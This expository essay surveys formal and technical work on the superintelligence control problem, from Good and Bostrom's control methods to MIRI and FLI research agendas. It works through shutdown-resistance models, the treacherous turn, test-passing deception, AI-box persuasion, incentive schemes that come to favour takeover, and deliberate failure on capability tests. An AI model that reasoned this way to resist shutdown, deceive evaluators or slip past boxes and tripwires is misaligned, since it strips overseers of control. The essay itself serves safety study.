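# Formal frameworks for the superintelligence control problem, and why technical work on it has been limited

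## The control problem and what it takes to formalise it

The superintelligence control problem is the question of how the people who build or use a superintelligence can ensure that it acts in their interests. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

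Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the phrase "control problem", which it describes as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do" (quoted in Agar's 2016 critical reply, *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*). Bostrom treated it as a new case of the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises whenever one party acts on another's behalf and may have aims of its own. *Superintelligence 13*, a discussion guide to the book, distinguishes the familiar case, in which a sponsor wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes, from the case in which a developer wants an AI to carry out the developer's wishes.

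Other dangers from very capable AI fall outside this definition. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reproduces a text in which the researcher Daniel Dewey distinguishes them from the control problem. He described the control problem as one in which a system pursues the task people gave it and finds a plan with side effects against their interests, such as taking over physical resources that they wanted for something else. Oppressive governments might also use such systems for violence, and the transition to an economy run by them might go badly. Dewey thought both worth studying, but closer to the risks of AI in general, such as autonomous weapons and unemployment. Solving the control problem would not protect people from a dictator whose system does exactly as he orders.

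### From Good to Bostrom

The worry about controlling intelligent machines is about as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 imagining that people might keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". The mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected that a good enough machine would design a better one, and that the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

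His better-known statement came a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later authors usually date to 1965. It opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the central passage, reprinted in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

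Good gave no argument that the proviso would hold. It is also odd, because it relies on the machine to tell us how to control it, and a machine that would do so honestly is already fairly well under control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made that proviso into a subject of its own. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, explicitly begins from Good's intelligence explosion. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Yudkowsky required that no design rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such measures might work for a while and would then fail completely. He also thought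 it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. On this view, Turing's power switch is no help, and safety depends entirely on the system's goals.

According to Burden et al., writers on the subject began in these years to use the tools of decision theory and to treat an advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value. Bostrom also worked this way, and his 2014 book gathered the arguments and sorted the possible remedies into capability control (limiting what a system can do) and motivation selection (shaping its goals).

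For some time afterwards, even people who took the problem seriously thought it was distant. Dewey wrote in 2015 that AI research was at least a few decades from superintelligence. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, at a time when AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in lectures in Toronto, republished by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He cited a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each. The share of these jobs that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).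 Christiano says that any figure for the risk is a subjective opinion. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15%.

### A robot with two actions

The formal work takes its vocabulary from decision theory, and a household robot with an off switch can illustrate most of it. The robot is an *agent*, meaning that it takes in information about its situation and chooses among actions. Every hour it has one load of laundry to do and two possible actions. It can *work*, with a 20% chance that someone in the house switches it off before the load is finished. Or it can *block*, wedging a piece of plastic over its off switch and then doing the laundry late.

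A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose laundry on time is worth 10, late laundry 7 and no laundry 0. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Working has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Blocking the switch is certain to produce late laundry, so its expected utility is 7. A robot that maximises expected utility over a single hour will therefore work and leave its switch alone.

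Suppose now that the shift lasts two hours, that the plastic stays in place once the robot has wedged it there, and that nobody switches the robot on again before the shift ends. The choice in the first hour now affects what the robot can do in the second. The standard way to describe such a situation is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of every next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the fact that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's utility for the whole shift is the sum of its rewards. Here is the robot's process in full:

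| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On, switch free | work | on, switch free | 0.8 | 10 |
| On, switch free | work | off | 0.2 | 0 |
| On, switch free | block | on, switch blocked | 1 | 7 |
| On, switch blocked | work | on, switch blocked | 1 | 10 |
| Off | none | off | 1 | 0 |

A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Under the policy "always work", the robot's expected utility is 8 in the first hour and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 in the second, because it has a 0.8 chance of still being on, for a total of 14.4. Under the policy "block first, then work", the total is 7 + 10 = 17. No other policy does better, so a robot that maximises expected utility over two hours disables its off switch. Over a ten-hour shift, blocking first gives an expected utility of 97, compared with about 36 for always working.

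The robot is rewarded only for doing laundry, not for staying on. It blocks the switch because it can't do laundry when it is off.

However, the result is fragile. The robot does not block if the shift lasts one hour. If the chance of a switch-off falls from 20% to 10%, working scores slightly higher than blocking over a two-hour shift, 17.1 to 17. If the designer credits the robot with 10 for each hour it is off, working scores higher by 20 to 17. Whether such a credit causes other problems is a question for the mathematical models of shutdown.

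### One sentence at three levels

The claim that a capable agent will resist being switched off matters because, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) points out, control of a robot ultimately depends on being able to switch it off. People can argue for or against the claim in prose, with a mathematical model, or with running software. A *formal framework* is a set of mathematical definitions in which someone can state a claim about control exactly and then prove or refute it. A *software framework* is running code, such as a test environment or a container that isolates a program, in which someone can try the claim out.

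*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a simple prose argument about an agent whose goal reaches some way into the future. If the agent is still around then, it can often make success more likely, so it has a reason to stay around even if it places no value on its own survival. This is one case of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as survival and acquiring resources. Bostrom qualifies the argument. The reason holds "under a fairly wide range of conditions" and "to some degree", and a program that can copy itself may have little use for any particular copy, so long as something with the same goal carries on.

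The great merit of an argument of this kind is that it covers agents nobody has yet designed, but it doesn't specify how wide "a fairly wide range" is. The laundry robot has a goal, a future and an off switch, yet whether it blocks the switch depends on the length of its shift. Lowering one probability from 20% to 10% reverses the answer, and nothing in the prose argument would lead a reader to expect this.

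Turning the sentence into mathematics requires deciding what each word means. "Switched off" is the easiest to define, as a state that the agent cannot leave and in which it earns no reward. "Capable" usually becomes "optimal", meaning that the agent follows whichever policy has the highest expected utility. This substantially changes Bostrom's claim, which was that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals, whereas the laundry robot recognises everything in its table but nothing outside it.

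"Resist" is harder to define. If it means picking an action that lowers the probability of reaching the off state, then a robot that does the laundry in the cellar, far from anyone who might press the switch, counts as resisting, whatever its reason for being there. A stricter definition might require the agent to give something up in order to stay on, as the robot gives up 3 points in its first hour. "Will" also needs a definition. The sentence is about capable agents in general, so the theorem has to cover many utility functions and specify whether the result holds for all of them or for most, and how to count "most" when there are infinitely many.

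The sentence leaves out the person at the switch, so formalising it requires a further choice about how to model them. The robot's table treats that person as a fixed 20% chance, but real people press a switch for reasons. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models the person as a second player and finds that an agent which takes its reward function for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. Bostrom's prose does not include that exception.

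Exceptions like this are a large part of the reason for doing the mathematics. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* asks for a solid formal understanding of why confidence in a system is justified, as well as the confidence itself. Still, the theorems are conditional. They show that an agent blocks if it has these rewards and maximises their sum in this process. Agar complained that Bostrom ran together the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce a system with the goal of human extinction and the claim that, if a system did form that goal, people could do little to stop it. Agar thought that Bostrom's thought experiments supported only the second, conditional claim, and he expected progress in AI to keep its condition from being met. He was writing about prose arguments, but his point applies equally to theorems, since no proof about the laundry robot can show that anyone will build a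 machine like it.

Running software can test whether the "if" applies to actual systems. Coding the robot's table and watching the program block its switch would not be evidence, since it would only repeat the arithmetic. The informative tests use AI systems that companies have trained, but nobody can write down the table for these systems, and it is not clear that they maximise anything in the required sense. Burden et al. note that many AI systems learn by maximising expected reward. They add that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose their behaviour by maximising a utility function, and that it is an open question whether a superintelligence would.

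So the experimenter needs a different set of definitions. These must specify the system and its version, what serves as the off switch (a button, a script or a written notice that shutdown is coming), what the system has learned about the switch, and whether anyone has told it plainly to allow the shutdown. Most importantly, they must specify which observable behaviour counts as resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which the experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. This criterion is clear and anyone can apply it to a log file, but it would also count a model that had misunderstood the instructions, which is not what Bostrom had in mind.

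The same paper sets out the argument from such tests to the general worry in three steps: some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations; without substantial intervention, some future ones will too; and some of those will do so when their acts would lead to existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* finds existing tests far too limited to support the last step, and suggests that most of the results from twelve of the models in one set of experiments might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. The laundry robot example cannot supply the missing evidence, because its comparison of 17 with 14.4 applies to a trained system only if someone can show that the system has a goal lasting beyond the next hour and treats being off as an hour without laundry.

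## Bostrom's eight methods of control

Chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* sets out eight methods for controlling a superintelligence. Boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires are forms of capability control, while direct specification, domesticity, indirect normativity and augmentation are forms of motivation selection. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said one aim of the book was to break the control problem into smaller problems that researchers could work on. The list partly does this, but each method relies on a quantity that Bostrom describes only in ordinary words, and anyone who wants to prove something about the method has to define that quantity first.

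### Two agency problems

The principal-agent problem between a project's sponsors and the engineers they hire has ordinary remedies. In a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher gives the example of company owners, who pay their managers partly in shares and monitor their work.

When the agent is the system itself, Bostrom thinks watching its behavior is no longer enough. He imagines researchers who test an AI in a sealed environment, find it cooperative and sensible, adjust it until the results are as good as they could be, and then release it, with disastrous consequences. While the AI is weak, it has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, because people would shut down or alter a system that misbehaved. Once it is too strong to stop, that reason disappears and it acts on the goals it had all along. Bostrom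 calls this the *treacherous turn*.

More testing doesn't help if a system with bad goals can pass as often as one with acceptable goals. Suppose a developer is initially 50% confident that a system's goals are acceptable, and that a system with acceptable goals passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a system with bad goals passes only 10% of the time, one pass raises the developer's confidence to about 91%. But a system with bad goals that recognises the test and tries to pass will also pass 99% of the time, so the developer's confidence stays at 50% however many tests the system passes.

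The argument assumes a system that already has long-range goals, knows when people are testing it and can keep pretending to be safe. A system that couldn't hide its goals would reveal them, and Bostrom has no proof that every system would learn to hide them before anyone noticed. Still, the possibility of such deception undermines some simple reassurances. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought the book gave too little attention to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. But someone would have to do this to a machine that had passed every test. Bostrom therefore wants the control methods in place before a system becomes superintelligent, since afterwards it might have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could constrain it.

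### Limiting what the system can do

*Boxing* means restricting the channels between the system and the world. Physical boxing takes away robotic arms and other equipment. Bostrom has no great objection to it, but he worries that people will overlook some channels. For example, a computer can produce radio waves by moving electrons inside its processor, so its keepers would need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. He also expects some sponsors to reject a machine that the box makes less useful.

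Informational boxing restricts the system's messages, in the extreme case to "yes" or "no" answers to typed questions. Bostrom objects that a person still reads the answers and can be manipulated. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) describes experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and other people played its gatekeepers, each of whom would earn $10 by refusing to let him out. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. Five trials with one persuader and a $10 stake are weak evidence of how often gatekeepers would give in, but they show that some do.

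The bandwidth of a box is easy to define. A choice among "yes", "no" and "undetermined" carries at most 1.6 bits, and a choice among a thousand probability estimates carries about 10. But bandwidth measures only how many different messages a system could send, not what effect they have on whoever reads them. A single "yes" to the question of whether a reactor design is safe could matter more than a page of digits. Boxing is supposed to limit the system's influence, and Bostrom gives no measure of that.

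*Incentive methods* leave the system's abilities alone and arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals. Bostrom considers placing the system among other AIs with which it has to cooperate, but his most exact proposal uses cryptographic tokens, which are strings of numbers that the AI could not produce for itself. Before building the AI, its developers generate the tokens, store them securely, and arrange to destroy them if it ever tries to seize them. They then give the AI the final goal of receiving tokens. The first token gives it 99% of the greatest utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom concludes that the AI would always cooperate if it believed that defecting, which means doing anything less than its best for its principals, carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and that cooperating brought the risk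 below 1%.

Cooperation has the higher expected utility, but only narrowly. Suppose the maximum utility is 1 and an AI that loses one token gets no more. If it cooperates, its chance of receiving the first token is above 0.99 and the token is worth 0.99, so its expected utility is above 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 even if no other token ever arrives. If it defects, it has at best a 0.98 chance of getting every token, for an expected utility of 0.98. After each token, the same comparison applies to the remaining utility, which is a hundred times smaller. A long-term plan to secure the whole supply is therefore never worth the extra risk.

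However, both percentages are the AI's own beliefs, and Bostrom doubts that developers could rely on them. The AI may worry that the people who administer the tokens will make mistakes, become incapacitated or lose power to someone else. Suppose it believes the risk of losing the next token is 3% if those people stay in charge and 2% if it takes control. Cooperating is then worth at most 0.97 and taking control at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, so the same utility function now favours a takeover.

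Bostrom has two further doubts. The first is that an AI might suspect it is living in a simulation, and so might care more about other rewards than its keepers' rewards. (He also considers exploiting this suspicion, since the AI might behave as it expects the simulators to want.) The second, more practical doubt is that people may be unable to tell whether what the AI has done is good for them. The example has numbers for everything except how well the AI has served its principals, and without a measure of that, "cooperate" and "defect" have no definite meaning.

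*Stunting* weakens the system itself, for example by running it on slow hardware or giving it little memory. Bostrom points out that too much stunting leaves the developers with an ordinary piece of software, while too little leaves them with a system that can overcome its handicaps. They might instead restrict the system's data to a narrow subject such as peptide chemistry, but a very capable reasoner could infer much about the world from facts that look narrow to us.

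Armstrong makes this last worry more precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A reasoner that could weigh every possible explanation by its length in this sense would extract as much from the data as anyone could. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, but a superintelligence would approximate them better than we can, so its keepers can't know how much information a question gives away. Stunting requires a measure of what a system could work out from its data, and the obvious mathematical definition relies on these uncomputable lengths.

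*Tripwires* detect danger and trigger a shutdown. Bostrom distinguishes behavioural tripwires, such as detectors for radio signals from inside a box, from ability tripwires, which respond when the system improves too quickly or nears a certain level of skill. Content tripwires monitor its internal processing for suspicious changes, such as in how it represents its final values. He thinks tripwires are useful during development, but an advanced system might evade them in a way nobody foresaw, and developers might lose patience with repeated shutdowns and disable them.

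A related trap is the honeypot, something the AI would want but has been ordered not to touch. Armstrong thinks honeypots are important in early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognize them. He has more confidence in checking a random sample of the system's answers, chosen after it has given them, provided that people could have solved all the questions themselves with enough time. If a thousand sampled answers are all correct, the developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the system's answers are wrong. But a single lie may matter, and a system that lies once in every ten thousand answers would pass a check of this size about 90% of the time.

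The error rate is well defined, though it may be the wrong thing to measure. Most tripwires don't have a well-defined error rate. To set a tripwire, a developer has to specify how much an internal representation must differ from yesterday's to count as a change of values, or how much skill counts as dangerous.

### Shaping what the system wants

*Direct specification* means working out what we want and writing it into the system, either as rules or as a goal to pursue. The best-known rules are Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and most of his stories show how they would go wrong. Bostrom thinks that knowing what we want and coding it precisely are both hard. Even the rule that an AI must stay in its box requires a definition of "the AI". Armstrong asks whether this includes a copy of its code, a slightly altered copy, different code that behaves the same way, or several separate programs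 that together do what it would do.

Many of the failures described in this literature are fairly easy to construct, such as a machine that wants to make people smile and fills the galaxy with fake smiles. *Superintelligence 14*, the next instalment of the discussion guide to the book, points out that such cases show only that a few people, thinking briefly, have not found a watertight specification. It asks what a thousand researchers might manage in a decade. One reason for pessimism is that value may be fragile, so that a small error could ruin it, as one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

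In mathematical terms, the dispute is about continuity. If a specification close to the right one always leads to a world nearly as good, a thousand careful researchers might well be enough. Settling the dispute would require a utility function for human value and a way to measure the distance between two specifications, neither of which Bostrom or his critics have.

*Domesticity* leaves developers with less to specify. They give the system goals that concern only a small part of the world, so that it has no reason to interfere with the rest. Bostrom suggests that this would combine well with boxing, because the AI would be confined and also have no reason to escape. But modest goals can have far-reaching consequences, as he had argued in the previous chapter. An AI whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made ten, and may go on building computers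 to check the count. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 14* was surprised that Bostrom, after making this point, still expected domesticity to be easier than specifying values directly.

The word *impact* is undefined here. Physical disturbance is a poor measure of it, because turning on a lamp disturbs a vast number of air molecules and matters to almost nobody, while one sentence can start a war. A definition would need a baseline for comparison, such as the world in which the AI does nothing or was never built. It would also need a measure of difference from that baseline that gives very little weight to changes like the movement of air molecules. Designers of software agents have since tried several such measures, known as impact penalties.

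In *indirect normativity*, the developers specify a process for finding out what we value, rather than the values themselves, and leave much of the intellectual work to the AI. Bostrom's main example is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The AI would start from what people want now and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished they were. It would then act on the wishes these extrapolated selves share, and hold back where their wishes conflict. Nobody has to write down a theory of value, and the developers don't impose their own opinions on everyone else.

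But the process has to determine *what we would want*, which depends on at least two things that are undefined. The first is a function from a person's present wishes to their idealised ones. A participant in the same discussion gave the example of wanting a cookie but declining it because he is watching his weight, when he would eat it at once if he learned that he had three months to live. The phrase "if we knew more" leaves open which facts he learns and whether their order matters. The second is a rule for combining different people's wishes. Another participant pointed out that some people want as many children as possible and others want an untouched environment, and saw no reason to expect that thinking longer would reconcile them. If the AI acts only where wishes agree, someone has to decide how much agreement is enough and whose wishes count.

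The AI's final goal could be to carry out the process and then act on the result, or it could be to satisfy whatever the process *would* produce, with the calculation only as a means. The second version, which Bostrom mentions in a footnote, has the advantage of leaving the AI free to find the answer another way. We would want this if a detailed extrapolation of billions of people might involve simulating them and those simulations could suffer.

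*Augmentation* avoids designing motives. The developers start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a computer emulation of a decent person's brain, and make it more intelligent. Bostrom cautions that the method is available only if this kind of technology arrives first, because an AI written from scratch has no decent motives to start from. Some members of the reading group had a more basic worry. Brain injuries can transform a person's character, so large changes to an emulated brain might do so as well. There is no measure of how far motives have changed. An enhanced mind will face choices that the original could not have understood, so its wishes about them cannot be compared with the original's.

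### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Chapter 10 of the book sorts superintelligent systems by the job people give them. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* pursues an open-ended goal without further orders. A *tool* is software that, unlike the others, does not pursue goals. *Superintelligence 15* gives the example of a program that continually reads scientific papers and turns them into good popular books. Bostrom is not much reassured by tools, because a program that searches widely enough for a solution to a hard problem may find one that is as dangerous as an agent's plan.

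The choice of system largely determines which methods of control are available. An oracle suits boxing and domesticity, because answering questions requires very little contact with the world. A genie has to act, so it can't be boxed as tightly. A sovereign acts on its own, so controlling it depends almost entirely on its motives.

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had analysed oracles before the book appeared, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and Armstrong's later paper sets out the case more briefly. He concedes that a superintelligent oracle could probably persuade its keepers to release it if it wanted to, but argues that a safe oracle is still strictly easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and neo-Nazis would each build a different autonomous AI and call it safe, because each group would have to give it most of their own values. They would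 all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong writes that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi "is not relevant" to a safe oracle. Since a full description of a group's values is very long, he estimates that leaving it out makes the task easier by many orders of magnitude.

This compares the lengths of two descriptions that nobody has written. The oracle's is plausibly shorter, but "accurately" leaves a lot to specify. Bostrom notes in chapter 10 that an oracle that takes open-ended questions needs some way to rank the true answers by how informative or appropriate they are. A system can also mislead people by carefully choosing which truths to tell.

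One safeguard is to put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, and to trust the answer only if they agree. They could then deceive the questioner only by all telling the same lie. This safeguard is weaker when there are fewer possible answers. If the answer is a three-digit number, there are hundreds of possible lies, so oracles that lie independently will rarely agree, but if they can only answer "yes" or "no", any that lie will give the same answer. Restricting an oracle's output, which helps to box it, therefore makes comparing answers less reliable.

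Armstrong would also add motivational control, where he finds a further conflict between ease of use and ease of verification. Training an AI to behave safely by rewarding it is much easier than writing down a utility function that would have the same effect, but it is much harder to be sure what the "messy incomprehensible result" of training is doing than to check that a system follows a given utility function.

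### Why limits on capability are temporary

Bostrom asks which combination of methods suits a given situation. Capability control has a place in the combination, especially during development, but he thinks only motivation selection can last. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a map of the book's reasoning, reconstructs this inference in two steps. Capability control is unreliable because a superintelligence would probably see ways to affect the world that we don't, so only motivation selection has a chance of preventing a takeover.

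*Superintelligence 13* also argues against relying on even a perfect box. A confined AI is less useful than a free one, so sooner or later someone less careful will build an unconfined AI that overtakes it. Capability control would then resemble a slowdown in research, which helps only if people use the time. The guide says this may be too gloomy, since a controlled system might be almost as useful as a free one, or useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation. It also mentions the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks AIs' values matter less than whether they are part of our institutions. In his view, we can trust our neighbours without knowing whether they share our values, because the same laws bind us.

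The argument for motivation selection only rules out the alternatives, so it gives no reason to think that motivation selection will work. The treacherous turn also remains a problem. If good behaviour is poor evidence of good motives, developers need another way to check whether they have given a system good motives.

A later edition of the book adds an afterword but has the same eight methods under the same headings. Bostrom's subsequent work on the subject turned towards politics. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) derived a set of aims for policymakers from the features that would make superintelligence an unusual political problem.

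### Options and motivations

More recently, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reworked the scheme in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), which divides the task into motivation control and option control. An AI's options are the results it could bring about by acting in different ways, and they depend on its environment as well as its abilities. Option control is therefore broader than capability control. It includes making cooperation more attractive, which need not limit the AI.

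Danaher found it confusing that Bostrom counted incentive methods as capability control, since they seem to work on what the system wants. Carlsmith's distinction between options and motivations resolves this, because most incentive methods change the AI's options without changing its motivations. The token scheme shapes both, since the developers choose the AI's final goal and also decide what earns a token.

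The division also fits easily into decision theory. An AI will attempt a takeover if it expects its best takeover plan to turn out better, by its own standards, than its best cooperative option. Suppose it values cooperation at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It will then attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. Boxing and stunting lower that chance, while rewarding cooperation raises the value of cooperating. Motivation selection changes how the AI values the outcomes, and if it values even a successful takeover at less than 60, it won't attempt one however likely it is to succeed.

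Carlsmith is interested in cases where neither kind of control is complete. Most employees who don't steal, for example, are somewhat averse to stealing and also have few good opportunities to do it. Rewards work only if the AI believes that people will deliver them and can't get more of the same reward by taking over. Carlsmith is most optimistic about rewards that an AI wants soon, before a takeover could supply them. Bostrom's tokens, with 99% of all possible utility in the first one, are an extreme version of the same idea.

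The simplest argument for safety in this scheme is that the AI is unable to take over. To support it, developers might put the system in a simulated setting, get it to try as hard as it can to take over, and show that it fails. But they would need to know that it was really trying, because a system planning a treacherous turn would have a strong reason to fail on purpose.

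## The 2015 proposals to turn the analysis into mathematics and software

Within months of Bostrom's book, researchers began to propose definitions for some of these missing quantities. MIRI published a technical agenda in 2014. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded the previous year to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, issued an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, along with a list of research priorities. It then compiled a longer survey of questions for potential grant applicants. That summer, FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. FLI funded Marcus Hutter's project on the control problem three years later, in its second round of grants.

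Dewey (2015), in *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, divided the field into technical foresight, strategy and system design. Technical foresight means working out what properties superintelligent systems might have, and a result would be a claim precise enough to prove or refute. A good candidate from FLI's *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is whether agents with most final goals would want to control a region of space whose radius grows in proportion to time, and in what sense of "most". Strategy means working out how society can best reduce the risk, and its results would be reasons for preferring one course of action to another. System design would produce methods for building a reliable machine or containing an unreliable one. Dewey thought this work might matter most if superintelligence arrived surprisingly early.

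### Proving that a system meets its specification

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sorted the computer science research by the ways a system can fail. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system right, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Security means keeping unauthorized people out. Control concerns whether people can correct the system once it is running, a much narrower meaning than in "control problem".

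Verification is the closest of these to what most people would mean by proving an AI safe. Its theorems have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For example, if the laundry robot's shift lasts two hours and the chance of a switch-off is 10% an hour, a robot that maximises expected utility leaves its switch alone.

The robot can still cause trouble even if the theorem is true. φ may be false, perhaps because the family has a toddler who presses buttons, and a robot that learns this may block the switch after all. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt repeatedly. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition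 of "beneficial" to check ψ against. Verification therefore does not solve Bostrom's difficulty with direct specification.

However, it can establish ψ for real code. Russell and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which computer scientists have checked mathematically against a formal specification. This check gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. André Platzer, who won one of the 2015 grants, had used his verification tool KeYmaera to analyse the safety of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The analysis took considerable effort, and he proposed to make such analyses easier for systems that contain AI.

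A system that learns is harder to verify because its designers don't know what it will have learned. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, but Russell and colleagues note that they require prohibitively large samples. In the simplest case, a learner that fits all its examples needs about (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε of them, where *N* is the number of rules it could have learned, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If writing down a rule takes a million bits, *N* is 2 to the power of a million, and an error rate of one in a million requires about 700 billion examples. Even then, the guarantee applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples, not to a treacherous turn, in which the system meets a situation unlike any in its training.

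FLI's survey acknowledges that formal verification may be too expensive for whichever team comes closest to building a superintelligence. As a fallback, it suggests that researchers could identify the most dangerous kinds of bugs, such as those that do not appear during testing or disappear when a programmer looks for them. They could also persuade the people who maintain programming languages to make programs raise an error by default when a number grows too large for the memory that holds it. Such a default is far more modest than a theorem about superintelligence, but it is much more likely to reach the people writing the code.

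The survey's long-term part is closer to Bostrom's list. Its security section has headings for software, psychological and hardware containment, tripwires, and detecting an intent to deceive. Its control section pairs domesticity with *corrigibility*, which means not resisting correction or shutdown by the people responsible for a system.

### Stating the problem before solving it

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought program verification was crucial but left it out of MIRI's agenda because an active community was already working on it. They wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help make a system safe and not merely intelligent, and that nobody could safely delegate to an AI.

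The last of these tests excludes a lot. A capable machine could help to improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, and most goals would give it a reason to do so. But programmers can't rely on a machine that has a reason to deceive them to explain how to build machines that won't. Good, by contrast, had been willing to let the machine tell us how to control it.

Of the six topics that remained, four concern agents that reliably pursue whatever goals they have: how they model a world that contains them, how they choose, how they reason about logical facts they haven't worked out, and how they reason about agents smarter than themselves. The other two are how to make agents tolerant of their designers' mistakes and how to specify good goals.

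Soares and Fallenstein wanted work on each topic to begin by producing an exact statement of the problem. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play it, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why a chess program's shortcuts ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked an account like Shannon's, and that where mistakes can kill people, some of the theory has to be developed before the machine is built.

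Several of their problems require definitions that look easy but are hard to write down. Suppose an agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its designers have defined diamond exactly, as an arrangement of carbon atoms. The agent's model of the world may be a computer program with no part called "atom", and the agent may later switch to a model based on quantum physics. The designers then need a rule for finding diamond in whatever model the agent has. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem *ontology identification*.

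Defining the best action raises a similar difficulty. Consider an agent playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the copy's move is held fixed, the agent always gains 1 by defecting. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 1 each, and cooperation is better. A definition of "best action" has to account for this link, even though neither player can affect the other. It also has to cover an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that matches the agent's move only 98% of the time.

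The agenda cites a few results of the kind it aimed for. Bárász and colleagues had designed agents that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove suitable facts about each other, and had written a working program as well as the proofs. A negative result also counted as progress. Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive way to assign initial probabilities to logical sentences, and Sawin and Demski then showed that no program could even approximate it.

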